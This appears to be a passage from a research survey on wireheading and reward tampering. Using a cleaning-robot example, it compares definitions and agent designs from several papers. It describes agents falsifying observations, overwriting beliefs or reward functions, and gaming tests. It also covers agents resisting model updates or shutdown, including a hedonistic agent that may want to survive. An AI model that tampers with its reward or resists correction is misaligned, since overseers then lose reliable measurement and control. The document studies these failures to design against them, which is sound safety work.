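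Everitt and colleagues prove that a reward function immune to false observations exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. They call this condition weak but not trivial. In a random or unfamiliar environment, a policy can be reliable only if its observations reveal something about the features that matter. The cleaning robot, for example, can't keep the floor clean with a fixed sequence of moves when people walk in at unpredictable times, so its policy has to react to what the camera shows.

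The proof has little practical use, because a designer who can write down the right policy could install it directly. People use reinforcement learning when they can recognise a good result but don't know the best way to get it. A useful reward function must therefore reward methods that nobody thought of in advance, so it must use observations to determine whether the task is complete, and the agent may be able to falsify those observations.

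A looser check on the history might still help. The scoring routine could withhold reward when ten dirty tiles become clean in a single step without the brushes turning. The robot would then need to fake a sequence of images in which the tiles become clean one at a time, and run its brushes to match. Each added check makes the deception harder, but also makes the routine more likely to reject a legitimate method that its designer didn't foresee.

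History-based rewards also assume that the record and the reward function are intact. An agent that could rewrite its stored list of past actions could record a detour to the fake diamonds as two steps and a stop. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original function can't penalise an agent that has already replaced it, so history-based rewards don't prevent route 2, although designers can combine them with current-reward-function optimisation.

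A full history also grows with every step. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a reward function could instead read the agent's belief, which is a shorter summary of the history.

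## Editing beliefs or the rule that updates them

A robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt has a reason to close its eyes. If its reward depends instead on how clean it believes the floor to be, closing its eyes gains it nothing, because the dirt it saw a moment ago is still part of its model of the room. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* bases a design on this idea to keep agents from falsifying their observations with a delusion box.

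He gives his own dogs as an example. They are out of sight and he can't hear them, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He judges how they are doing from a mental model built up over time, and uses what he sees at the moment only as evidence for that model. A delusion about the dogs would make it harder for him to look after them, so he has a reason to avoid it.

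### Rewarding the agent's model of the world

Hibbard computes utility, his counterpart of reward, in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from the whole history of its actions and observations. It then works out the utility of that history from the hidden states of the model. Since it is usually unsure what those states are, it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

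Here h is the history, q is the model, and z is one possible sequence of hidden states. For the cleaning robot, z would include which tiles are really dirty, and u_q could be the share of tiles that are clean.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the world contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. At each step the agent bets on the variable's next value, and a correct bet is worth 1. The agent normally observes the variable, but it can replace the observation with any value it likes. If it leaves its observations alone, it is certain to win three bets out of four and wins the other half the time:

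0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

If the agent always fakes the observation, it loses track of the variable and averages only 0.5, so it has a reason not to. If the designer instead scored each bet against the observation, the agent could show itself whatever it had bet on and win every time.

Hibbard's general reason is that an agent of this kind gets more utility when it can estimate the relevant parts of the world more precisely, and it has to keep observing to do that. He notes that this reason no longer applies in a deterministic world once the agent has an accurate model, because it can then predict everything without looking. Even in the betting example, one true observation after each change is enough for the next three bets, so faking the observations in between would not change the agent's utility. Hibbard also acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class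 of agents.

### Writing in the most rewarding belief

In these examples the agent can falsify its observations but not its conclusions. Majha and colleagues point out that an agent able to edit its memory can falsify its conclusions too. If a reward function takes beliefs as input, the counterpart of the most rewarded image is the most rewarded belief, b_max. For the cleaning robot, this is any belief that assigns probability 1 to each of the ten tiles being clean. In route 5, the robot writes those ten probabilities into the memory that holds its belief. In route 6, it replaces the update routine with one that returns those probabilities whatever the camera shows. The camera image can remain accurate in both cases. The scoring routine is unchanged, so the robot still can't get more than 1 per step.

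How long a false belief lasts depends on how the robot computes its next belief. In Majha and colleagues' model, the update rule computes each belief from the full history of actions and observations, so an intact rule would replace the false belief at the next step. They therefore describe the agent in route 5 as cutting the connection between the rule and the stored belief.

Many machines save computation by revising the previous belief instead of going back over the whole history, so a false belief can carry over. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the robot multiplies its odds that a tile is clean by the likelihood of the new image if the tile is clean, divided by its likelihood if the tile is dirty. Suppose an image of dirt is 19 times as likely when the tile is dirty. If the robot starts at even odds, one such image lowers its probability that the tile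 is clean to 5%. But if it has edited that probability to exactly 1, its odds are infinite and stay infinite after division by 19. It will then keep believing that the tile is clean however much dirt it sees, even with its original update rule.

This works only if the robot assumes the tile never changes. If its update rule allows a one-in-ten chance at each step that someone muddies a clean tile, the probability that the tile is clean falls from 1 to 0.9 before the next image of dirt arrives, and to about 0.32 afterwards. The robot would have to keep rewriting the belief, or take route 6.

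A false belief can also do more damage than a false image, because the robot plans with its beliefs. The robot can limit the damage by editing only the ten probabilities that the scoring routine reads and leaving its beliefs about the stairs unchanged, but even then it would no longer know which tiles to clean.

### Whether exact Bayesian updating prevents this

Under exact Bayesian updating, an agent has no choice about what to believe, because its starting assumptions and evidence determine its beliefs. Majha and colleagues raise the possibility that this leaves the agent no room or incentive to influence its beliefs, but say it is unclear whether that is right. The answer depends on whether "Bayesian updating" means the mathematical rule or the code and stored numbers that carry it out.

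The mathematical rule prevents one kind of self-deception. An agent that follows it can choose which evidence to collect, but it can't expect that evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction it prefers. Suppose the robot gives a tile a 0.6 probability of being clean, and a close look would show for certain whether it is. If the robot looks, its probability has a 0.6 chance of becoming 1 and a 0.4 chance of becoming 0, which averages to the original 0.6. When the reward is the average of the ten probabilities, the robot therefore can't expect to gain by looking away from dirty tiles.

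With another reward function, the robot could gain by closing its eyes. Suppose the scoring routine counts a tile as clean whenever the robot's probability that it is clean is at least 0.5. If that probability is 0.6, the robot gets full credit for the tile if it doesn't look, and 0.6 on average if it does. It therefore has a reason to keep its eyes shut unless it can clean the tile quickly enough to make up the difference. It would not have edited anything, and its beliefs would be correct given its evidence. Whether Hibbard's remedy works for this robot therefore depends on how the reward function uses the beliefs, as well as on how the robot forms them.

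Bayes' rule determines which number is correct, but the agent can still overwrite the bits that store it. Majha and colleagues give the example of a cleaning agent that updates perfectly and then edits the address where it stores the result. Requiring exact Bayesian updating at every step closes route 6 in theory, because it assumes that the agent can't influence the update rule. An engineer would still have to build a machine whose update code the agent can't change. Even then, route 5 would remain open if the agent could write to the stored belief.

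Freezing the update code would also block improvements to it. Majha and colleagues note that an agent embedded in its world can rarely compute exact updates, so the code will usually only approximate them.

Two formal results on self-modification also leave the question open. Hibbard proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, but he assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. A robot that can reach its own maintenance port violates that assumption. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) lets an agent rewrite its policy or its utility function at any step, but not its beliefs. It also assumes that the agent's predictions about the world don't depend on the modifications the agent makes.

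Exact updating lets the agent accurately predict what an edit would do. Before the robot writes anything, it can work out that the tile will still be dirty and that the stored probability will be 1. Whether it makes the edit depends on whether its objective measures the state of the tile or the stored probability.

### When a new model reverses the reward

Beliefs and reward can also become mismatched when the agent has no reason to deceive itself. Everitt and colleagues use the term predictive model for the part of an agent that forecasts observations and produces beliefs in the process. These beliefs may be lists of probabilities or the internal states of a neural network, and two models can encode the same belief differently.

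In their example, an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the agent is a cleaning robot, state 1 is a clean tile, state 2 is a dirty one, and the scoring routine returns the first number as the reward. Under the first model, the robot gets 0.9 when it is 90% confident the tile is clean. After a switch to the second model, the same belief gives a reward of 0.1, and the robot would get 0.9 by becoming 90% confident the tile is dirty. It could do that by spreading mud, even though its owner has changed neither the floor nor the scoring routine. Tampering could cause such a switch, but so could ordinary further training.

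An agent that foresees how a new model would change its later behaviour may have a reason to keep its current one. The robot expects that its successor under the second model would dirty the floor, which scores badly by its present standards. Everitt and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to pair any change to the model with a matching change to the reward function. Without that, the robot might resist a software update that would improve its vision.

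An agent that plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions has no instrumental reason to influence its future models, whether to preserve or corrupt them. The full comparison of these two attitudes to future change belongs in the discussion of designs that remove the reason to wirehead.

Both conclusions assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption is easy to break. Suppose the robot's owner can see its map of dirt on her phone and mops any tile marked as dirty. The robot would then have a reason to record clean-looking tiles as dirty whenever it was unsure, because she would make certain they were clean. It would falsify its map in this way, in the opposite direction to b_max, even if it cared only about the real floor.

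### Reading the belief correctly

A stable predictive model is still not enough, because the reward function must also correctly identify which beliefs mean that the agent has done its task. If it rewards other beliefs, the agent can get reward by doing whatever leads it to hold them. The robot's network might contain one pattern of activity for "the tile is clean" and another for "the camera will show a clean tile". The two occur together as long as nobody tampers with the camera, so a designer could easily connect the reward to the second by mistake. The robot could then raise its reward by putting a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera, even though it knew the floor was dirty.

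Hibbard faces a similar problem because his agent learns its model only after the designer has written the utility function. He has the designer supply specifications, such as text descriptions or images, which an algorithm then tries to match to structures in the learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. He assumes suitable matching algorithms exist and doesn't describe them in detail. His toy agents only need to identify a single variable from a short description, which is far easier than finding "dirt" in a neural network.

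The belief also has to contain the relevant fact. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track something only if that thing could affect a later observation. In their gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent starts with a clear view and can get it back after tampering, so tracking the real diamonds behind the fakes helps the model predict what the agent will see. If the fakes permanently covered the agent's whole view, the real diamonds would no longer affect what it saw. A model trained only on prediction could then forget them without its predictions getting worse.

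### Present beliefs and edited ones

Majha and colleagues say that an agent with belief-based rewards may be motivated to falsify its beliefs. An earlier version of Everitt and colleagues' paper claims that none of the agents it considers has an incentive to do so. The two positions are compatible because they concern agents with different objectives:

- Judging by present beliefs: choose the plan with the highest expected sum of R(b̂_k), where b̂_k is what the agent's current update rule would conclude from the actions and observations that the plan leads to.
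- Judging by later reward: choose the plan with the highest expected sum of R(b_k), where b_k is whatever the agent's memory will actually hold at step k.

Suppose the cleaning robot can either keep cleaning, for an average reward of 0.6, or edit its beliefs and stop. If it stops, only a tenth of the floor will be clean, but its memory will record all ten tiles as clean. At γ = 0.9, ignoring the time the edit takes, the two objectives rank the plans as follows.

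| Plan | Value judged by present beliefs | Value judged by later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cleaning | 6 | 6 |
| Edit beliefs and stop cleaning | 1 | 10 |

Both versions of the robot predict that after the edit the floor will be dirty and the memory will be false. The first rejects the edit because it judges the outcome by the state of the floor, and the second accepts it because it judges the outcome by the reward that the scoring routine will compute from the memory, so more accurate beliefs would not make them agree.

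Hibbard reasons in the first way when he explains why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts that addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his wife, and he judges that outcome by what he values now.

An agent that searches through many plans and judges them by its current beliefs may choose one that its learned model wrongly predicts will go well. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the planner exploits the model without editing it. They expect it to be less dangerous because it usually makes the agent ineffective. Hibbard likewise observes that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading, such as accidentally harming itself because it mistakes a dangerous object for a safe one.

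Agents that learn by trial and error from rewards are closer to the second objective, since their learning algorithm uses whatever number the edited memory produces. Majha and colleagues simulated only routes 1 to 4, so they did not test this. In a similar maze experiment by Metoyer, the agent gets reward when its resettable "needs" fall, but these needs are not beliefs about the world.

In a task where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, only 2 of 80 training runs succeeded when the agent could reset its needs, compared with 71 of 80 when it couldn't. Even with the reset, an agent could earn more by reaching the goal. An agent that never reached it could earn at most 0.75 per episode, however often it reset its needs. On every maze layout that Metoyer checked with the reset available, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting once or twice and still reaching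 the goal. The trained agents' choices of action stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn the better plan. In one set of runs, Metoyer subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each reset, and every run learned the task.

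## Which acts count as wireheading

The resets in Metoyer's maze were wireheading in a broad sense, because they changed numbers from which the program computed reward. But Metoyer had built the reset into the maze as an ordinary action, so the agents could use it without breaking into anything. Some definitions of wireheading depend on which part of the machine the agent changes and others on what the designer intended, so a case like this can count under some definitions but not others.

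### Sorting acts by what they change

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) credit Toby Ord with the initial idea of dividing wireheading into types. They draw a causal diagram of the agent and its environment and check each node for misspecification, where the designer got a rule such as the reward function wrong, and corruption, where the agent's actions or some other cause later changes the rule. Majha and colleagues adopted the diagrams, and all six of their routes are corruptions.

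Everitt and colleagues later replaced this scheme with their account of reward tampering. An earlier version of their paper lists three kinds of tampering: with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with its inputs. The last version lists two, because it treats tampering with feedback as a way to influence the reward function.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the word "wireheading" only for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. Its examples are setting the reward register and, in people, taking drugs that act like dopamine. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) uses the word much more broadly. It lists eight scenarios and adds sensory illusions as a form of "indirect wireheading".

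| What the agent changes | Everitt and colleagues, earlier version | Everitt and colleagues, last version | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward value (route 1) | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering | Wireheading | Direct stimulation |
| Reward function (route 2) | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering | Switch to an easier goal; reward inflation |
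| Observation (route 3) | Input tampering | Input tampering | Input tampering | Indirect wireheading |
| Observation function (route 4) | Input tampering | Input tampering | Input tampering | Indirect wireheading |
| Belief (route 5) | No name of its own | No name of its own | No name of its own | Change of ontology |
| Belief-update function (route 6) | No name of its own | No name of its own | No name of its own | Change of ontology |
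| The people who give feedback (no route) | Feedback tampering | Reward function tampering | Not listed | Changing human desires |

If a reward function reads the agent's beliefs, a false belief is a false input, so "input tampering" could also cover routes 5 and 6. Yampolskiy suggests that a clever agent might disable part of its reward mechanism by changing its ontology, meaning its internal way of representing the world. No route covers manipulating people because Majha and colleagues assume that nobody supervises the agent once it is running.

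The table leaves out three of Yampolskiy's scenarios. Two describe what an agent might do after it gains control of its reward, not how it gains control. It might turn more and more matter into memory to hold an ever larger reward, or kill people who could interfere with its reward. In the third, the agent repeats a simple rewarding action forever, which most other writers would call specification gaming.

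Eurisko is an old example of a program switching to an easier goal. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's recollection that he would often come in to find it "dead". During the night, it had changed its own rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making productive new discoveries, which let it meet its standard by doing nothing. H59 had only claimed false credit under the existing scoring rule, but here Eurisko changed the rule itself.

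In the LessWrong post's narrow sense of "wireheading", whether an act counts depends on which code writes the reward. If a separate program writes 1.0 into the cleaning robot's reward cell, that is wireheading, but if the last line of the scoring routine does the same thing, that is reward function tampering. The post still groups both with input tampering, describing all three as "about 'not caring about the real world'", and describes specification gaming as caring about the real world in the wrong way.

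### Comparing an agent with its dualistic twin

Majha and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to every kind of agent and environment. They also wanted it to depend on what the agent does and not on how it represents its reward. Let q be the program that specifies an environment, and Π(q) the set of all possible policies in it. Their five definitions are:

1. An agent is dualistic if no arrow runs from its action a_t to any node except the state s_t. Its set of policies is Π_D(q).
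2. An agent is partially embedded if it is not dualistic. Its set of policies is Π_P(q).
3. An environment is non-simple if Π(q) ≠ Π_D(q) and Π(q) ≠ Π_P(q).
4. A partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q) for each non-simple environment q.
5. A partially embedded agent is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) ∩ Π_P(q) = ∅ for each non-simple environment q.

An agent is wirehead-vulnerable if access to its own parts changes its set of policies, and strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the sets with and without that access share no policies. Majha and colleagues explain that a vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead and a strongly vulnerable one always does, but they say it is unclear how to tell the two kinds apart reliably.

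It is also unclear whether the sets contain the policies available to an agent or the ones it would choose. If they contain every available policy, then Π_P(q) is presumably the set of all possible policies and no environment is non-simple. Every partially embedded agent would then count as strongly vulnerable, because there would be no environment in which to test it. Dropping the third definition would not help. A robot that can write to its reward cell can also leave the cell alone and clean, so every policy available to its dualistic twin is also available to it. The two sets would therefore always overlap, and no agent could be strongly vulnerable.

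The definitions make more sense if each set contains the policies an agent would choose, meaning those with the highest return. The paper's abstract supports this reading, since it refers to embedded agents that "choose to behave differently" from dualistic ones. The third definition then excludes environments where all policies are equally good, such as when the reward is always 1.

Even on this reading, the word "each" in the last two definitions is a problem. With its reward cell clipped at 1 and γ at 0.9, the cleaning robot would give up four steps of reward to make a lasting edit, but not five. If the edit takes five steps, the robot cleans just as its dualistic twin would. Their sets of policies are then the same in that environment, so the robot is not wirehead-vulnerable, although it would edit its memory if its maintenance port were one step closer. For any agent that discounts the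 future in this way and has a finite maximum reward, there is some environment where the edit takes too long to be worthwhile, so no such agent meets the definition.

Replacing "each" with "at least one" would probably bring the definition closer to what Majha and colleagues meant, but almost every reward maximiser with write access to its memory would then meet it. To find out whether a particular robot will wirehead in a particular house, one would have to compare the two sets of policies for that house alone.

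The policies can also differ for reasons other than wireheading. If a robot's motor shakes its camera, the robot is partially embedded because its actions directly affect its observations. It may drive more gently than its twin to keep the image sharp, and the definition would count this as wireheading. Majha and colleagues concede that their definition may wrongly include some cases where an agent corrects a human mistake. They find it hard to see why an agent would correct a faulty reward function without guidance, but they can easily imagine one improving its observation function. Allowing such corrections makes an agent harder to predict, but forbidding them limits how much it can improve itself.

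### Conditions the designer relied on

Everitt and colleagues instead ask whether the agent has violated a condition its designer relied on. For the reward function, these conditions distinguish maintenance from tampering, and they typically require the agent to leave the function's source code and training feedback alone.

A reward function relies on some relationship between what it observes and the features of the world that matter for the task. For example, dirt on a tile may show up as a dark patch in the image. Under one test, an agent tampers with the input only if it takes this relationship outside the range the designer intended. The relationship can also vary harmlessly, as when the agent turns its head and the camera points elsewhere.

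Under this test for inputs, which depends on the resulting relationship, neither driving gently nor installing better camera software is tampering. The test for reward functions is stricter about repairs because it depends on how the change was made. Suppose the robot finds that its scoring routine counts a white rug as clean floor, opens its maintenance port and fixes the mistake. The reward function now matches the intended one, but the robot has tampered if the designers were relying on it to stay out of that port.

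If the definition of wireheading relies on designers' intentions, even a complete record of what happened inside the machine may not show whether an act counts. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If this is true, the algorithms are already tampering with their reward process if their task was to serve useful content, but they are doing what the company intended if it only ever wanted likes. Metoyer's reset raises the same question, and sometimes a designer will never have thought about the condition at issue.

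Majha and colleagues' definition relies on less information about intentions, but applying it still requires judgement. Whoever draws the diagram has to decide what belongs to the state and what belongs to the observation, which Majha and colleagues call a difficult modelling choice.

### Taking control of a measurement

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong accepts definitions that start from a particular causal diagram but thinks they miss some cases. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets reward for increasing air pressure. It could rewrite its reward counter, threaten the people who decide its reward, make all the world's barometers read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. He considers all four clear cases of wireheading. If the AI instead filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really would rise. Armstrong calls this a failure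 of alignment, but not a central example of wireheading.

By his definition, an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel for some implicit goal instead of moving towards that goal, and the channel then stops measuring the goal. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures. In the carbon dioxide case, if the implicit goal was better weather for people, high barometer readings no longer indicate that the AI has achieved it. The case would count as wireheading without the narrowness condition, which it fails because the AI changes the whole atmosphere to get those readings.

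Narrowness comes in degrees, though. Armstrong imagines the domes around the barometers growing until they merge into one around the planet. Building that single dome would no longer be wireheading, so there must be unclear cases in between. A commenter on the post objects that no reasonably simple objective would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. Unclear cases may therefore be rare, but the objection doesn't help classify one that does occur.

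Armstrong's definition also depends on what people want. If they only care about a high score in some game, an AI that raises the score by any means is doing what they want. He also doesn't call every pursuit of a bad measure wireheading. Teachers who drill pupils for a test are aiming at the test result, but drilling is ordinary teaching and usually doesn't take control of the measurement.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses a similar distinction without requiring the channel to be narrow. In the paper, an agent that writes summaries can raise its reward by writing better ones or by controlling the measurement process so that it reports higher scores. Only controlling the measurement is wireheading. An agent that grades its own summaries can wirehead just by giving itself a high grade, without editing memory.

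### Five hard cases

The table below applies the definitions to five cases. For Everitt and colleagues, it shows whether the act counts as reward tampering. Some answers are stated in the papers, and the rest follow from their definitions.

| Case | Majha and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Yampolskiy | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat that circles for points | No | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
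| Picture held before the camera | Depends on the diagram | Yes | No, input tampering | Indirectly | Yes |
| Virtual reality | Depends on the diagram | Yes | No, input tampering | Indirectly | Depends on the goal |
| Faulty GPS receiver | Only if the car alters the receiver's output | Yes | No, input tampering | Indirectly | Only if the car triggers the fault |
| Repaired sensor | Yes, wrongly | No | No | No | No |

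In the video game CoastRunners, the boat's designers wanted it to win a race, but it went round in a small circle, collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats. Majha and colleagues, like Everitt and Hutter, blame a flaw in the reward function, which the boat did not change. The loop does fit Yampolskiy's scenario of endlessly repeating a rewarding action. Armstrong says it is probably not wireheading because the game offers little else to do and hitting targets is part of it. He would find the word more natural for a similar loop in SimCity, where the score measures how well the player runs an entire city.

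The picture is hard to classify under Majha and colleagues' definition of wireheading because it could belong to either the state or the observation. They loosely define observations as the part of the world that directly affects the sensors, which would include a picture taped to the lens. But Everitt and Hutter mention another convention, in which the state is the position of every atom in the universe. The picture then belongs to the state, and even a dualistic robot could tape it to the lens. An embedded robot with no better way to cheat would have the same policy, so the definition would not count the picture as wireheading. This agrees with the LessWrong post, which treats input tampering as a problem of limited observation that can also arise without embedding.

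Everitt and colleagues count putting a picture in front of the camera as wireheading. They consider only the features that matter for the task, because relative to the whole world the camera still works correctly and shows whatever is in front of it.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest that people build virtual reality devices partly to fool their own reward functions about how interesting their circumstances are. Yampolskiy goes further and counts television, books and films as delusion boxes. He writes that a machine might create a virtual world in which its task is complete and place itself there. Under Armstrong's definition, a cleaning robot that moved into a simulated clean room would be wireheading if its owner wanted a clean floor, but a person who puts on a headset because they enjoy the game would not be.

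In the GPS case, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Everitt and Hutter classified this as a misspecified observation function in 2018, but Everitt and colleagues later classified it as input tampering. Either label could be right, depending on the bug. If the car triggers the bug by sending the receiver a malformed message, it has changed how the receiver reports its position. If instead the receiver always reports the destination under a certain bridge, a car that parks there gets an unintended high reward without changing anything. Everitt and colleagues say this kind of gaming is not input tampering.

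A repair can raise the reward without any cleaning. If a scratch on the lens makes one clean tile out of ten look dirty, the robot gains 0.1 per step by correcting the image. Under Majha and colleagues' definition, this can count as wireheading, because the robot has acted on its observation function and behaves differently from a robot that could not do so. Armstrong's definition excludes it because the camera measures the floor better afterwards. An edit that raises the reward without any work on the task therefore deserves a closer look, but the increase doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

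### Are there only two kinds of misalignment?

Majha and colleagues conjecture that there are only two kinds of misalignment, wireheading and specification gaming. They define misalignment as a divergence between the agent's goals and its designers' goals. Their argument concerns reward functions that a person programs before launch and never updates.

Wireheading is hard to separate from specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. If the specification is "maximise the number in the reward cell", overwriting the cell satisfies it, so wireheading becomes a form of specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues say in one place that reward tampering excludes gaming and in another that input tampering is a kind of gaming. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*,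 Skalse, Howe and colleagues avoid the problem by defining reward hacking by its harm rather than its method. They say it occurs when optimising an imperfect substitute for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Both a robot that edits its cell and one that covers dirt with a rug could fit this description.

One way to separate wireheading from specification gaming is to use the term "specification gaming" only when the reward computation is intact. If an agent that only maximises the reward it receives gets high reward without doing its task, then almost by definition either it has changed the reward computation (wireheading) or the original computation rewards the wrong thing (specification gaming).

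This still leaves gaps. Everitt and Hutter ask whether anything other than the agent might modify a reward function. If a power surge made the robot's scoring routine reward dirt, the robot would have a bad goal even though it had not tampered with anything and the designer's original function was correct. The discount factor can also be wrong. A robot with γ = 0.9 never fetches the mop that would let it clean better, although its owner may care about the floor years from now. Its reward function still scores every floor correctly and has no flaw for the robot to exploit.

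The more serious counterexample is an agent that learns a goal different from its reward. Suppose all the dirt in the robot's training rooms was dark, and its network learned to remove dark patches. In a house with black tiles, it scrubs the clean tiles while pale dust collects elsewhere. Its scoring routine is correct and intact, and gives it a low reward. The robot is neither wireheading nor gaming the specification, because either would have raised its reward.

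Everitt and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside. They limit their paper to outer alignment, which concerns the training process, and exclude inner alignment, which concerns the goals of the trained model. They cite Hubinger and colleagues for this distinction. The LessWrong post also notes that changing an agent's reward function need not change the goal its policy pursues.

Everitt and Hutter's formal measure of misalignment would include the scrubbing robot, because it compares goals directly:

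misalignment = E[ |u_human − u_agent| ]

u_human and u_agent are the utilities that the designer and the agent assign to a history, with u_human averaged over anything the history leaves uncertain. Both are first rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The expectation E is over the histories that the agent's actual behavior produces. For the scrubbing robot, u_agent depends on the number of dark patches and u_human on the amount of dirt, so the two can differ greatly even though the reward function is right.

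A commenter on Armstrong's post gives a similar example. More air blocks more cosmic radiation, so an AI that gets reward for raising air pressure might learn the goal of protecting the Earth from radiation and build an iron shell around the planet. The commenter sees wireheading as a special case of this problem, in which the goal the AI happens to learn concerns its own workings, such as the number in its reward counter. If that is right, wireheading in trained systems is one kind of mistaken learned goal, and whether an AI wireheads depends on which goal it learns in training.

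Language models raise a further difficulty because they can exploit a test unconnected to their training reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses "task gaming" for cases where a model exploits an evaluation it knows about, such as a set of test cases, against the user's intention. It distinguishes this from exploiting a misspecified training reward, which can also produce flattery or deception. A model in use may cheat on a user's test cases while nothing is computing a reward for it. A broad definition of misspecification, as any failure by the designers to specify a training process that produces the right behaviour, would include both this and mistaken learned goals. It would also include every other failure except tampering, so the conjecture would no longer rule anything out.

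## Agent designs that remove the reason to wirehead

The cleaning robot may have no reason to change its scoring routine even if it can edit every line. Whether it has one depends on which reward function it uses to judge the futures it imagines. Similarly, the robot that could edit its beliefs had a reason to do so only if it judged the outcome by what its memory would later hold.

Designers can also try to keep the agent away from the reward process by isolating or encrypting it, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that this would work indefinitely as agents become more capable. They look instead for designs under which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

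### Two objectives that differ in one subscript

At step k, an agent can compare plans by predicting the states s_t that each would lead to, up to some last step m, and adding up the rewards. If Θ_t is the reward function in memory at time t, there are two ways to do the sum:

- standard objective: Σ R(s_t; Θ_t), for t = k+1 to m
- current-reward-function optimisation: Σ R(s_t; Θ_k), for t = k+1 to m

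The standard agent scores each future state by the reward function that will be in place when that state arrives. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation scores them all by the function it has now. As in the earlier example, replacing the routine with one that always returns 1 takes the robot three steps with no reward, and γ is 0.9. If the robot then stops cleaning, which leaves only a tenth of the floor clean, the edit is worth 7.29 under the standard objective but only about 0.73 under current-reward-function optimisation. Cleaning is worth 6 under both, so only the standard robot makes the edit.

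The reward cell doesn't appear in the second sum. The agent calculates each term from a predicted state, so a plan to write 1,000 into the cell is scored only on the predicted state of the floor. Current-reward-function optimisation therefore removes the reason to take routes 1 and 2. It leaves routes 3 and 4 open if the reward function takes observations as input, which is why Everitt and colleagues combine it with rewards based on beliefs.

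The agent would score more if Θ_k were more generous, but Θ_k is already set when the agent chooses, so no action can change it. At the next step, however, the agent judges by Θ_{k+1}. If someone else has replaced the routine by then, the agent pursues the new one from then on.

### From the Gödel machine to observation-utility agents

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that changing now leads to higher utility than keeping the current code and possibly finding a better rewrite later. The program may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one, so a function that returned 1 for everything would normally be rejected.

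Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent tampering with its reward function. His rule protects the function but not its inputs. The typical utility in his paper is the expected sum of future reward inputs, which the machine stores as bits in its own state. If the machine could write to those bits, doing so would raise its utility under the original function. Schmidhuber assumes, in one of his example axioms, that only external inputs can change them. He also says that the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, in "uninteresting environments" where the most rewarding policy is to repeat one pleasure-giving action forever.

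In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed observation-utility maximisers, agents that do without a reward signal. A reinforcement learner tries to predict what its reward function will output, so it has a reason to take control of that output. An observation-utility agent instead applies its own utility function to the observations it expects. Demski and Garrabrant write that an advanced reinforcement learner works against each attempt to stop it from wireheading, but that the problem vanishes with Dewey's agents.

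That is true of the reward signal, but a utility function computed from observations can still assign its highest score to a photograph of a clean floor. Dewey's agents also need to get a utility function from somewhere, and he suggested that they could learn one, starting from several candidates and a human-written account of what counts as evidence for each.

### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

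In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues studied how an agent will change itself if it can make any change. Their agent can rewrite its utility function or its policy at every step, which is more freedom than any real agent has. They chose this extreme case because an agent that refrains from harmful changes when every change is available will also refrain when few are.

They compared three agents that differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future and in whether they realise that modifying themselves will change their later actions.

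- The *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- The *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes.
- The *realistic* agent judges the future by its current function and correctly predicts how a change would alter its behaviour.

Suppose the cleaning robot can instantly switch to a function that always returns 1, and that it would then stop cleaning. At γ = 0.9, the three versions of the robot value the switch as follows.

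| Agent | Value of cleaning without the switch | Value of the switch | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its function |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the function that returns 1 is an optimal policy, because it achieves the highest possible value, 1 / (1 − γ). How the agent behaves after that is less certain. It may care only about surviving to enjoy its high utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not mind being shut down. Everitt and colleagues don't work out which agents end up in which condition.

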